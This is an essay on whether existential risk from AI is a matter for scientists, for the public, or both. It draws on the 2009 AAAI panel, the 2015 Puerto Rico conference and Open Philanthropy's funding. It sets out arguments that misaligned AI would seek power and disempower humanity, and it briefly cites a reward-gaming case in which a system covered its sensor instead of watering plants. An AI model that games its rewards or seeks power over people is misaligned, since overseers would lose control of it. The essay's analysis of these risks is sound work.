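# Should scientists or the public discuss existential risk from AI, and are these separate questions?

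## Two questions, and what it would mean for them to come apart

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) uses the general term "existential risk" for any danger to the entire future of humanity. Extinction is the clearest case, but a world in which people survive and can never overrule the machines that run it would also count.

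The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Safety research is technical and policy work aimed at reducing the dangers of advanced AI. Much of it is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend.

People often give a single answer to whether scientists should study and discuss existential risk from AI and whether the public should discuss it too, but the answers can differ. Someone might support the research but oppose the publicity because they think a small chance of catastrophe justifies funding some mathematicians but not frightening a hundred million people. Someone else might find that indefensible because the people exposed to the danger would be the last to hear of it.

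### The case for the risk, and the main reply

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's leading version of the argument in six premises. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that can pursue goals on their own, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power. That loss would be an existential catastrophe. The premise about seeking power rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue it.

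Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that the rest of the argument follows. Money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about such things that they would disempower all of humanity to gain power. Slight misalignment is not enough. A system that overvalues people drinking green tea has a wrong goal but threatens nobody. Researchers have real cases of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But many of these cases involve very simple systems, and Thorstad thinks that language models, which are trained on most of what humans have written about right and wrong, are much less likely to misread an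 instruction so badly. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a question is poor evidence of how it would act over a long task with real tools.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends the argument, granting that the objections have some merit but questioning whether they lower the risk to an acceptable level. An agent with an open-ended goal, one it can always achieve more fully, gains more from vast power than from moderate power. The paper presents the argument as credible on current research but not yet established as sound. The main open question is whether a highly capable system's other values would restrain it, and no one has yet built a system that would settle this.

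*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what safety researchers should work on, records growing evidence that existing AI systems can do some of the things that would undermine human control, and sometimes do so in certain scenarios. It still judges current abilities insufficient for a full loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the conclusion of Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, that extreme confidence is hard to justify in either direction. A reasonable person could therefore hold any of a wide range of probabilities, and much of the disagreement over publicity is between people whose estimates fall within that range.

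### Who the audiences are

Researchers, funders, officials and the public might all hear about the risk. The researchers include academics and the staff of frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Funders decide which research gets done. Officials can commission their own advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) synthesised the evidence with over 100 contributing experts, under a mandate from the nations that attended an AI safety summit at Bletchley in the United Kingdom. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The report describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

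Public outreach here means deliberately communicating with the public, everyone outside research and government, about the risk. Anyone can download the safety report, but few voters will, and publishing it is different from campaigning with it.

### Four answers

Two yes-or-no questions allow four combinations, and each has somebody who holds it or comes close.

Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, thought that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 or 30 years, and wrote that this was something "scientists and the general public should all be talking about". He meant all the changes it might bring, good and bad, not only extinction. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted the remark in May 2015, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Some protest groups also want both scientists and the public to talk about AI. When Transformer's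 *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* came out in November 2025, the campaign group PauseAI objected to the label "anti-AI" and described itself as a group for AI regulation and safety.

The research-only position is that experts should study the risk and funders should fund that research, without campaigns aimed at the public. Holden Karnofsky came close to it in May 2016, when he explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, would make the risk a priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the work was important and few people were doing it, but that drawing attention to the risk could feed inaccurate media coverage and lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. He published this on a public website and was interested in funding "thoughtful, credible, public analysis" of whether governments should step in, so he was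 not proposing secrecy.

Stop AI, a civil resistance group that blockades the offices of AI companies, is the nearest real example of the opposite combination, public discussion without research. Its published proposal calls AI safety "an illusion", on the grounds that no experiment could prove that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe forever. The group therefore wants to raise public awareness until governments ban such systems permanently. But it still wants technical experts in a US federal agency, provided they already believe that nobody can solve the control problem. The forum post *Open letter to doomers* fits the combination more closely, arguing that alignment is "literally and completely" impossible and that the only thing left to do is to persuade as many people as it takes to stop the technology.

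The science writer Philip Ball comes close to wanting neither scientists nor the public to discuss existential risk from AI. The headline of one article is *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), and the summary above another, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the danger as a story that the AI industry has imposed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) takes a similar view in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but accepts that AI carries many real risks. He thinks a decade of talk about doom has mainly made the frontier laboratories richer, and that safety research funded by worried donors has produced no demonstrated, working solution. He would welcome public argument about AI, but not about extinction by 2030. This position is hard to hold consistently, because persuading the public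 to stop discussing extinction requires discussing it publicly.

### What sceptics and believers agreed on in 2015

Alexander wrote his post in response to a series of press articles whose message was that real AI researchers, unlike Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, saw nothing to fear. He listed well-known researchers who took the danger seriously. He then said that the list was also misleading, because it suggested that researchers were split into two hostile camps, which he did not believe.

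The sceptics in those articles repeatedly argued that human-level AI was nowhere near, with no obvious path to it, and that demanding a ban on AI research was foolish. Alexander agreed, and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. In his account, both sides thought that a few bright people should start on preliminary parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or ban anything, and they differed only in which point they emphasised. He quoted Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and was perhaps the loudest sceptic, as saying that even a very unlikely and distant danger called for thought, precautions and guidelines. He also quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who said the stakes were high enough to justify time and effort even if the chance was small. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2015) summarised the post for the Future of Life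 Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, as saying that hype was bad and research was good.

This was agreement on a small research effort, with no panic and no ban. Alexander said it left serious differences over how quickly to act. Some thought engineers could deal with the problem when they came to it. Others feared a "hard takeoff", a jump in ability so sudden that any preparation would have to be finished beforehand. The agreement on research was also weak. Alexander had chosen his believers for their strong statements and taken his sceptics from the newspapers. When Slate Star Codex later covered a proper survey of researchers, 63% of them rated work on the problem as less valuable than other work in the field.

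The 2015 agreement also did not settle whether the public should hear about the risk. Alarming people can mean getting them to believe in a risk, worry about it, act on it or panic, and the advice "don't panic" ruled out only the panic. Davison, who is on Alexander's list, wanted the general public to talk about the risk. The post therefore does not support the research-only position.

The calm also depended on the threat seeming distant. LeCun said there was "quite a bit of time", and Alexander described a threat far off on the horizon. Ten years later Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast with one ending in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity in 2030. He has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In autumn 2026 he challenged Steven Pinker, a psychologist and long-standing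 sceptic, to a public debate for money. Pinker refused, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and then made his case to the public in a magazine essay that takes nearly an hour to read.

### Three senses of "come apart"

Whether the two questions are separate depends on what "separate" means, and three meanings are easy to run together.

The two questions have separate justifications if a good reason for research is not always a good reason for a public warning. Horvitz's reason shows how this could happen. A small chance of an enormous loss may well justify some researchers' salaries, but it doesn't follow that it justifies a national campaign, which costs more and may achieve less.

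The two questions are separate in practice only if people can research the risk without causing publicity and publicize it without disrupting the research. Karnofsky suggested in 2016 that researchers who oppose regulation might turn against the whole subject if they came to believe that talking about the risk leads to regulation. Concerns within the field can also become public, as they did in September 2026 when a departing Anthropic employee and a current one spoke publicly about their private fears.

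The ethical question is what people owe each other. People who would bear a risk may have a right to know about it and to help decide whether anyone takes it, even if telling them doesn't make them safer. Doctors, for example, tell patients about diseases that can't be cured. But an expert with a very uncertain estimate may have a duty not to terrify people with it.

The two questions may be separate in one sense but not in others. The reasons for scientists to study existential risk from AI might be completely different from the reasons to warn the public about it, yet leaks could make it impossible to keep the research private. Or researchers might be able to keep their fears private but have no right to do so.

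### A test with two thresholds

For justification there is a simple test. Let p be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe; a person's own estimate of it often goes by the name p(doom). Let L be the size of the loss. Then research is worth doing if

p × L × (share of the risk that research removes) > cost of the research.

A public warning has to pass the same test, but with different values for the share and the cost. The values of p and L don't change, because the catastrophe is the same.

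*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), works out a fuller version for spending in general. In his model, the ratio of what a society should spend on reducing the risk to what it should consume equals the effectiveness of the spending times the size of the risk times the value of life. He sets effectiveness at 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending cuts the probability of extinction by 0.01% of its level. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of life at 180, because US agencies value an American life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times a year's consumption per person. These cautious figures give 1.8%, so it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of national income, even counting only people now alive. Jones's more detailed baseline gives 15.8%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and the spending does little good.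 The model's main weakness is that Jones has to assume the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has measured it. He also treats all spending as one kind, so the model cannot be used to compare research with warnings.

As a made-up example, suppose the risk p is 5% and the loss L is 1,000, so the expected loss is 50. Research removes 2% of the risk and has drawbacks of 0.1, measured in the same unit as the loss. A warning removes 1% and has drawbacks of 0.7, which include the campaign itself, needless fear and hasty laws.

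| Illustrative case | Share of risk removed | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2% | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Warning that leaves research unchanged | 1% | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Warning that doubles what research achieves | 1% + 2% | 1.5 | 0.7 | +0.8 |
| Warning that halves what research achieves | 1% − 1% | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

If the two are judged separately with these numbers, research is worth doing for anyone who puts p above 0.5%, while the warning is worth issuing only if p is above 7%. Someone who puts p at 5% can therefore consistently support research and reject the warning. Someone who thinks p is close to zero, as Ball seems to, will reject both. Stop AI's view is also consistent, because if research removes none of the risk, it isn't worth doing at any value of p, and only the warning is left.

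This assumes that the warning doesn't affect the research. If the warning brings in talent and money and doubles what research achieves, the extra 2% counts as a benefit of the warning, and the result rises from −0.2 to +0.8. If the warning halves what research achieves, perhaps by making the subject disreputable among scientists, the lost 1% cancels everything the warning gained on its own. The result is then −0.7, and a higher p does not improve it, because the warning no longer lowers the risk.

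Larger stakes make this interaction matter more. Bostrom points out that on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk are worth an enormous amount. If L is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a warning that doesn't affect research gains 500 units and loses 0.7, a loss hardly anyone could object to. But if the same warning caused research to remove only 0.5% of the risk instead of 2%, it would do about 250 units of net harm.

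## Expert meetings held away from the public, 2008 to 2017

A closed meeting is the simplest way to discuss a frightening possibility without publicising it. The organisers choose whom to invite, keep reporters out and ask participants not to repeat what others have said. People can then raise half-formed worries, or admit what they don't know, without the press reporting it. Afterwards the organisers release a statement that the group endorses.

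Private expert meetings have obvious weaknesses. The choice of guests can determine the conclusion in advance. People who weren't there can't check how the group arrived at its statement, or how many members disagreed with it. The organisers also can't control how newspapers interpret the statement once it is published. Two such meetings of AI researchers, in 2009 and 2015, together ran into these problems.

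### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI lists 25 panel members, counting the two chairs. They were prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden.

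The panel did not include the writers best known for predicting superintelligence, though its terms of reference cited two of them. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965 that machines might one day design still more intelligent machines, in an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, had popularised the idea of a "singularity", when smarter-than-human machines make change too fast for people to follow. AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns that people could lose control of such machines.

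The members talked by email and phone for several months and then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the comparison but limited it, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing. The discussion was private, but the chairs always intended the public to hear the result. They wanted to produce a crisp report, as the biologists had, that both scientists and the public could digest.

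The panel divided its work among three subgroups. David Waltz led the subgroup on ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable for an autonomous system's mistakes and whether machines should display feelings they don't have. Milind Tambe's subgroup dealt with nearer-term disruption. It discussed privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning, and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that learns about its victims. David McAllester's subgroup examined the long-term fears that the public knew from films and novels.

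Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was sceptical of those fears overall. The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a singularity, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

### More research, and a message of comfort

The panel agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members wanted researchers to study the intelligence explosion itself, define the term better and distinguish the forms it could take, which would help show how likely each one was. The subgroup also suggested outreach to tell people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to share the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists".

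The order of these two recommendations is a problem. If nobody had yet properly defined an intelligence explosion, and judging its likelihood still required technical work, the panel had little besides its members' judgement to support telling the public that the likelihood was low. That judgement was worth something, since few people knew more about AI. But Horvitz and Selman did not set out the rationale they proposed to share. Their remark about disappointing progress came closest. They said a final report was still to come, but AAAI's page on the panel has only the chairs' report, some briefing slides and a link to a newspaper article.

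The panel therefore wanted a public campaign about existential risk from AI, with the message that people could relax, rather than the research-only position. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a memo for a Stanford University programme that grew out of the panel, explains some of the motive. Horvitz asked how anxiety about losing control of AI, which some people considered premature or mistaken, might slow or shut down research that could benefit humanity. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. He thought studies could either calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or show how to make those outcomes less likely. The Stanford programme was also more open than the panel had been, with plans for a new study every five years and a public archive of reports and deliberations.

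### The chair who disagreed

McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that discussed these fears, did not share its comfort. A commenter on an online forum later emailed him to ask whether anyone had made progress in "sharing the rationale", and posted his reply with his permission. McAllester wrote that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

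A forum comment is weak evidence, but McAllester had told a fellow computer scientist, Lance Fortnow, much the same thing in July 2009. In Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity* (2009), McAllester describes the chain reaction as a computer repeatedly improving itself. He would not commit to a date for computers outthinking humans, but said it could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Fortnow thought it would never happen.

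McAllester disagreed about how likely the chain reaction was, which was the point on which the panel proposed to reassure the public. He did not say that the chain reaction would be a catastrophe, and he was hoping to cause it. Horvitz also told a radio interviewer that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity. The interim report records "overall" scepticism and does not mention that the chair of the relevant subgroup dissented. Meeting in private may have helped members to speak freely, but it also meant that readers could not tell how much the members had disagreed.

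### The headline came first

Most people first heard about the panel from The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (July 2009), published the month before the interim report. The article opened with scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit some research. Several paragraphs later, it said they generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence. Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

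Some participants had begun to discuss the meeting with other scientists and in interviews, and Horvitz spoke to the newspaper, so nobody had leaked anything. He said he had felt the field would eventually have to make some sort of statement because more and more people were worried about intelligent machines. The article correctly reported that the scientists' worries included criminals with AI, lost jobs and robots that could kill on their own. But the panel had wanted to calm people about superintelligence, and the article ran on the front page under a headline about machines outsmarting people.

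Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who organised the 1975 meeting, told the newspaper that scientists should engage the public early, because once the two sides have become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food, people talk past each other. Mitchell, the Carnegie Mellon professor on the panel, said that he had gone into the private meeting very optimistic and had come out wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

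### How opinion shifted

In slides for a January 2015 talk called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. Members found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

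Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had started to work after more than 50 years of effort. Researchers had built planning and reasoning systems on the assumption that other systems would supply sight and hearing, and now other systems could. Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed far more computing power and data than anyone had then. Selman noted in an aside that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This counts against the panel's reassuring view, because its members included some of the best-informed people in the world, and within about five years an advance their field had not predicted had changed many researchers' minds.

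In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Selman defended the panel's consensus in 2008 that it was "almost too early to worry". He still thought that worrying then would have been premature, because AI was a very academic subject and few people used it. He attributed the later change partly to AI systems that worked and partly to people such as Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, who had made the concerns prominent. He was glad that the 2009 meeting had at least brought people together to discuss the issue, but he did not credit it with changing anyone's mind.

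### The warnings of 2014

Some very famous people had publicly raised the alarm about AI by the time researchers held another large private meeting on the subject. In spring 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article with Russell and Tegmark. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes its best-known passage, which imagines a superior alien civilisation telling humanity that it will arrive in a few decades. The four scientists wrote that humanity would surely do more than promise to leave the lights on, but that this was more or less its response to AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in the summer. In October Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like summoning a demon. In December Hawking told the BBC that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete with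 full AI.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates soon joined them. Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, quotes him as saying he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

The AAAI panel had hoped to address fears like these early, but six years later the public was hearing mainly from people who did not work in AI. Russell, a leading AI researcher, was an important exception, but when he and Hawking signed the same warning, the headlines focused on Hawking.

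### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Tegmark and several colleagues set up the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and it held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people came, according to the institute's year-end newsletter, *2015* (Conn, 2015). The organisers did several things differently from the 2009 meeting, possibly because they had learned from it.

The biggest difference from the AAAI panel was the guest list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz, Selman, Russell and all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, among the scientific organisers. At least five members of the AAAI panel attended, and this time so did the people who had been raising the alarm. Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped to pay for the conference, spoke at a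 session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Vinge then joined a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the danger. Other sessions covered jobs, law and how soon human-level AI might come, and the afternoons included time for small discussions on the beach.

The Future of Life Institute invited no journalists and did not announce the meeting until it was over. It also applied a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule, which usually lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. At this meeting, nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the event "genuinely secretive" and reported that the organisers would not provide a complete list of attendees even afterwards.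 The secrecy was temporary, though. Many speakers let the institute post their slides, and by October its website had a group photograph with everyone's name underneath.

On 11 January the organisers released an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. Conn writes that essentially everyone at the conference had signed the letter by the end. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, helped to fund the meeting. Its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists early signatories including Horvitz, the DeepMind founders and Thomas Dietterich, by then president of AAAI. Hawking and Musk also signed, and thousands of others added their names later.

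The letter was mild, calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. It mentioned avoiding "potential pitfalls" and suggested that AI might help end disease and poverty. The accompanying document listed superintelligence as one research topic among many.

### How a mild letter became world news

The next day CNET, a technology news site, published Statt (2015), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. The BBC ran the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* above a video of Hawking saying that AI would supersede humans. The signatories had asked for more research and had not pledged to rein it in. A news agency report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), had an accurate headline, but it also listed Hawking, Tallinn and Musk first among the signatories.

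Popular Science accused journalists of lying to their readers in this coverage. It pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted any of the researchers who helped to write the letter. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, told the magazine that the coverage alarmed her. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. Selman said that the letter was partly an attempt to calm the hysteria. The press always went for the extreme angle of AI taking over, he said, and "it's not that big of a worry for us".

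But Popular Science also amended its own account within the week. It had told readers that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were in the extreme minority, and that the institute wanted the question explored without any particular urgency. Then Musk announced $10 million for safety research and said that some outcomes might leave civilisation unable to recover. The magazine added an update conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence.

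Selman's remarks also show that a private meeting can hide what experts emphasize to each other. He spoke to the participants mostly about how much had changed, but mostly assured the magazine's readers that there was little to fear. In his slides for the conference, he said that progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically and that more researchers now saw human-level AI "and beyond" as approaching. He stressed to the magazine that a takeover was a minor worry and a job for "a few people" to define, though he also said that mainstream researchers expected human-level performance in some areas within 10 or 20 years. The statements don't contradict each other, because someone can expect rapid progress without expecting a takeover.

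The institute told supporters in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) that media outlets around the world, including the BBC, CNET and Popular Science, had featured the letter, and it did not treat the publicity as a disaster.

### Asilomar again, and a complaint about celebrities

In January 2017 the institute held a second large conference, at Asilomar. It produced 23 principles for AI research and development, which participants signed publicly. One was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there was no consensus about them. Another was to plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. The AAAI panel had met there eight years earlier and proposed to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

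In *Bart Selman Interview*, Conn (2017) asked Selman why he had signed. Selman said there was much more agreement than in Puerto Rico and that technical safety research had begun in earnest. He was "quite certain" that the risk was not zero and thought part of the research community should take it seriously, though perhaps not every person on Earth. He also thought researchers had a responsibility to educate the public. "We shouldn't scare everybody, but I think we should tell people," he said. His examples were fake videos, data privacy and unemployment. He therefore came close to the research-only position on extinction while supporting public outreach on nearer-term problems.

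Two months later Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, made the best-known complaint about public alarm. He told an audience in Cambridge that it was not helpful when people who were brilliant in their own fields commented on something they knew very little about, and that the media picked up their comments because they were celebrities. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the International Business Times report of the talk, quoted him as saying that a "general meme of fearfulness" drove away reasoned debate. His complaint gets some support from another of the site's articles, linked on the same page and headlined "Artificial Intelligence Scientists Discuss Doomsday Plans In Arizona Desert".

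The complaint had some merit. After the Puerto Rico meeting, researchers who wanted to talk about bugs, privacy and safe design had to spend their time denying that they were planning for a robot uprising. Selman also believed that newcomers to the field underestimated how quickly problems grow as systems get bigger, and that a huge increase in computing power might therefore produce only a small increase in ability.

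But some of the warnings came from AI experts. Russell had helped to write the 2014 article. Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had said in a 2011 interview that humans would probably go extinct and that technology would likely play a part. Hassabis said in Cambridge that the real danger would come from AI that could rewrite its own code without human oversight. There is also little sign that the warnings discouraged debate among researchers. They discussed the risk far more between 2014 and 2017 than before, at conferences including one that Hassabis had helped to organise and Musk spoke at. The warnings may not have caused this increase, since Selman attributed it mainly to better technology. The warnings' effect on debate among the general public is harder to judge, and Hassabis offered no evidence on it.

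Another reply is that some experts were reassuring the public before anyone had done the research. The clearest case is the AAAI panel's outreach proposal. Another, from 2015, is *Rise of Concerns About AI*, which Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in response to the celebrity warnings. They argued that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits on algorithms for learning and reasoning, but acknowledged in the same sentence that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility in depth.

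This doesn't make the experts as reckless as the celebrities. Dietterich and Horvitz gave a technical reason for their doubts, stated its limits, and called for further study and two-way communication with the public. Scientists also need to be able to give opinions before they have proof if they are to be useful. But if the complaint against Musk and Hawking is that they spoke confidently about an unstudied question, it also applies to the message the AAAI panel wanted to send in 2009. Hassabis has since voiced concern in public himself. At a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) event, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation".

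### What the closed door achieved

The organisers kept the Puerto Rico meeting private so that people would speak candidly without attribution. This worked in one respect, since the newspapers that seized on the letter had no remarks from inside the room to quote. Outsiders cannot check whether people really were more candid, which is a drawback of the format. The meeting also brought together people who had been dismissing each other from a distance, and they agreed on a text. Conn credits the conference with a large change, from relatively few AI researchers thinking about safety beforehand to near-unanimous support for the letter at the end. However, the institute was describing its own success, and a researcher could sign a call for "robust and beneficial" AI without believing in any risk of extinction.

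That vagueness probably helped the letter gather signatures, but it also made it easy to misread. Selman saw the letter as a way to calm people down. Musk signed the same text and within days was talking about the end of civilisation. To explain the signatories' concerns, journalists could turn to the accompanying document, which few people would read, or to Hawking and Musk, whose views were already well known.

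The organisers could have avoided some of this by leaving the famous names off the letter or sending it only to AI departments and companies. But they wanted to persuade a whole profession, and it is hard to reach thousands of researchers without reporters noticing. Musk's name attracted the wrong headlines, but he also paid for the research that the letter requested. A meeting with no public statement might have stayed out of the news, but it would have given researchers elsewhere no reason to change what they worked on.

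The Future of Life Institute soon abandoned its commitment to quiet. In June 2015 it held a media outreach dinner in San Francisco, and by October it had relaunched its website to draw more public attention to AI and other existential risks. In March 2023 it published another open letter, warning of an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories and calling for a pause. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, Bloomberg Businessweek contrasted this letter with the upbeat one from Puerto Rico.

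## Paying for research while avoiding publicity

A foundation can control publicity better than a conference organiser, because it can pay researchers without paying campaigners. The Open Philanthropy Project, created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, took roughly this approach when it began funding safety research in 2015. It became the main grantmaker in the field and now calls itself Coefficient Giving.

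### Why a funder feared publicity

In May 2016 Karnofsky, who led the work, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the results to be mostly good. His rough impression was that AI was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by accident, though the stakes made even a small chance important.

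He expected publicity to do harm in stages, first through inaccurate reporting, then through premature regulation, and finally by making AI researchers hostile to any discussion of the risk. He thought the first stage had already happened to some degree.

Karnofsky thought regulation in 2016 would probably slow down useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. Hostility from AI researchers would be a more direct problem for him, because he wanted the leading ones to do the safety research themselves. Their field gave them little incentive to do it, and they had little contact with the small organisations that already studied the risk.

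He also saw that a funder can create publicity by accident, because people paid to think and talk about the misuse of AI have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. He was still willing to pay for some policy analysis, because press attention, some of it exaggerated, had already made premature regulation "a live risk", and he thought careful analysis would improve the debate even if it only made the case for leaving AI alone. This weakens the argument for keeping quiet, since by his own account the public had already heard exaggerated claims.

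In a short investigation the year before, Karnofsky's organisation had been more hopeful. Its staff guessed that technical research would reduce the pressure for regulation, because people who saw computer scientists working on the danger would feel less need for governments to step in. If so, research partly replaces regulation, and whether that is attractive or worrying depends on whether one thinks regulation is premature or overdue.

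### Twenty-five conversations

Karnofsky had some evidence about how AI researchers felt. Over a couple of months, his staff asked for conversations with 35 researchers they did not already know well, making a special effort to find sceptics. They had held 25 of these conversations by the time he published, about three-quarters with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories and the rest with students and junior researchers.

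Karnofsky reported finding fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, and those with views generally supported his plans. A couple were highly sceptical, and a few well-known researchers he suspected of scepticism declined to talk.

By then the press had been running stories about killer robots for more than a year, so the conversations count against the idea that publicity alone turns researchers away. But they are weak evidence, because hostile researchers may have declined to talk, and those who did talk had a reason to be polite to a foundation that was about to make grants. Karnofsky also feared how researchers would react if they blamed talk of the risk for regulation, and in 2016 there was little regulation. The clearest finding was that most of these people had hardly thought about the subject, which was a good reason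 to pay some of them to do so.

### The open letter and the $10 million

Publicity can also bring in money for research. On 15 January 2015, four days after the Future of Life Institute released its open letter from the Puerto Rico conference, it announced that Elon Musk was giving it $10 million for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Six months later, the institute gave the same account in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), which says that the sight of such widespread agreement "moved Elon Musk to seed the research program".

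The letter was probably only part of the reason for Musk's gift. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told Mounk that Musk had been proclaiming his terror of AI since he met Demis Hassabis in 2012. Musk had also just attended the private conference, and CSER (2015), which counted him among its advisers, described the gift as following from the conference. He might have given the money even if the organisers had never published anything. But the letter let him present the gift as support for mainstream scientists, which made it look less like a billionaire's personal fear.

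The conference and the letter also influenced Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's organisation, which had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists gave so little attention to the arguments about risk. It paused that work when it heard about the conference, and sent people to attend. Afterwards it treated the letter as a reason to take the problem more seriously, whether the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI or had signed without thinking about it. In the second case, the people best placed to examine the danger were neglecting it. Since both readings favoured spending money, the letter did less to support that conclusion than it might seem.

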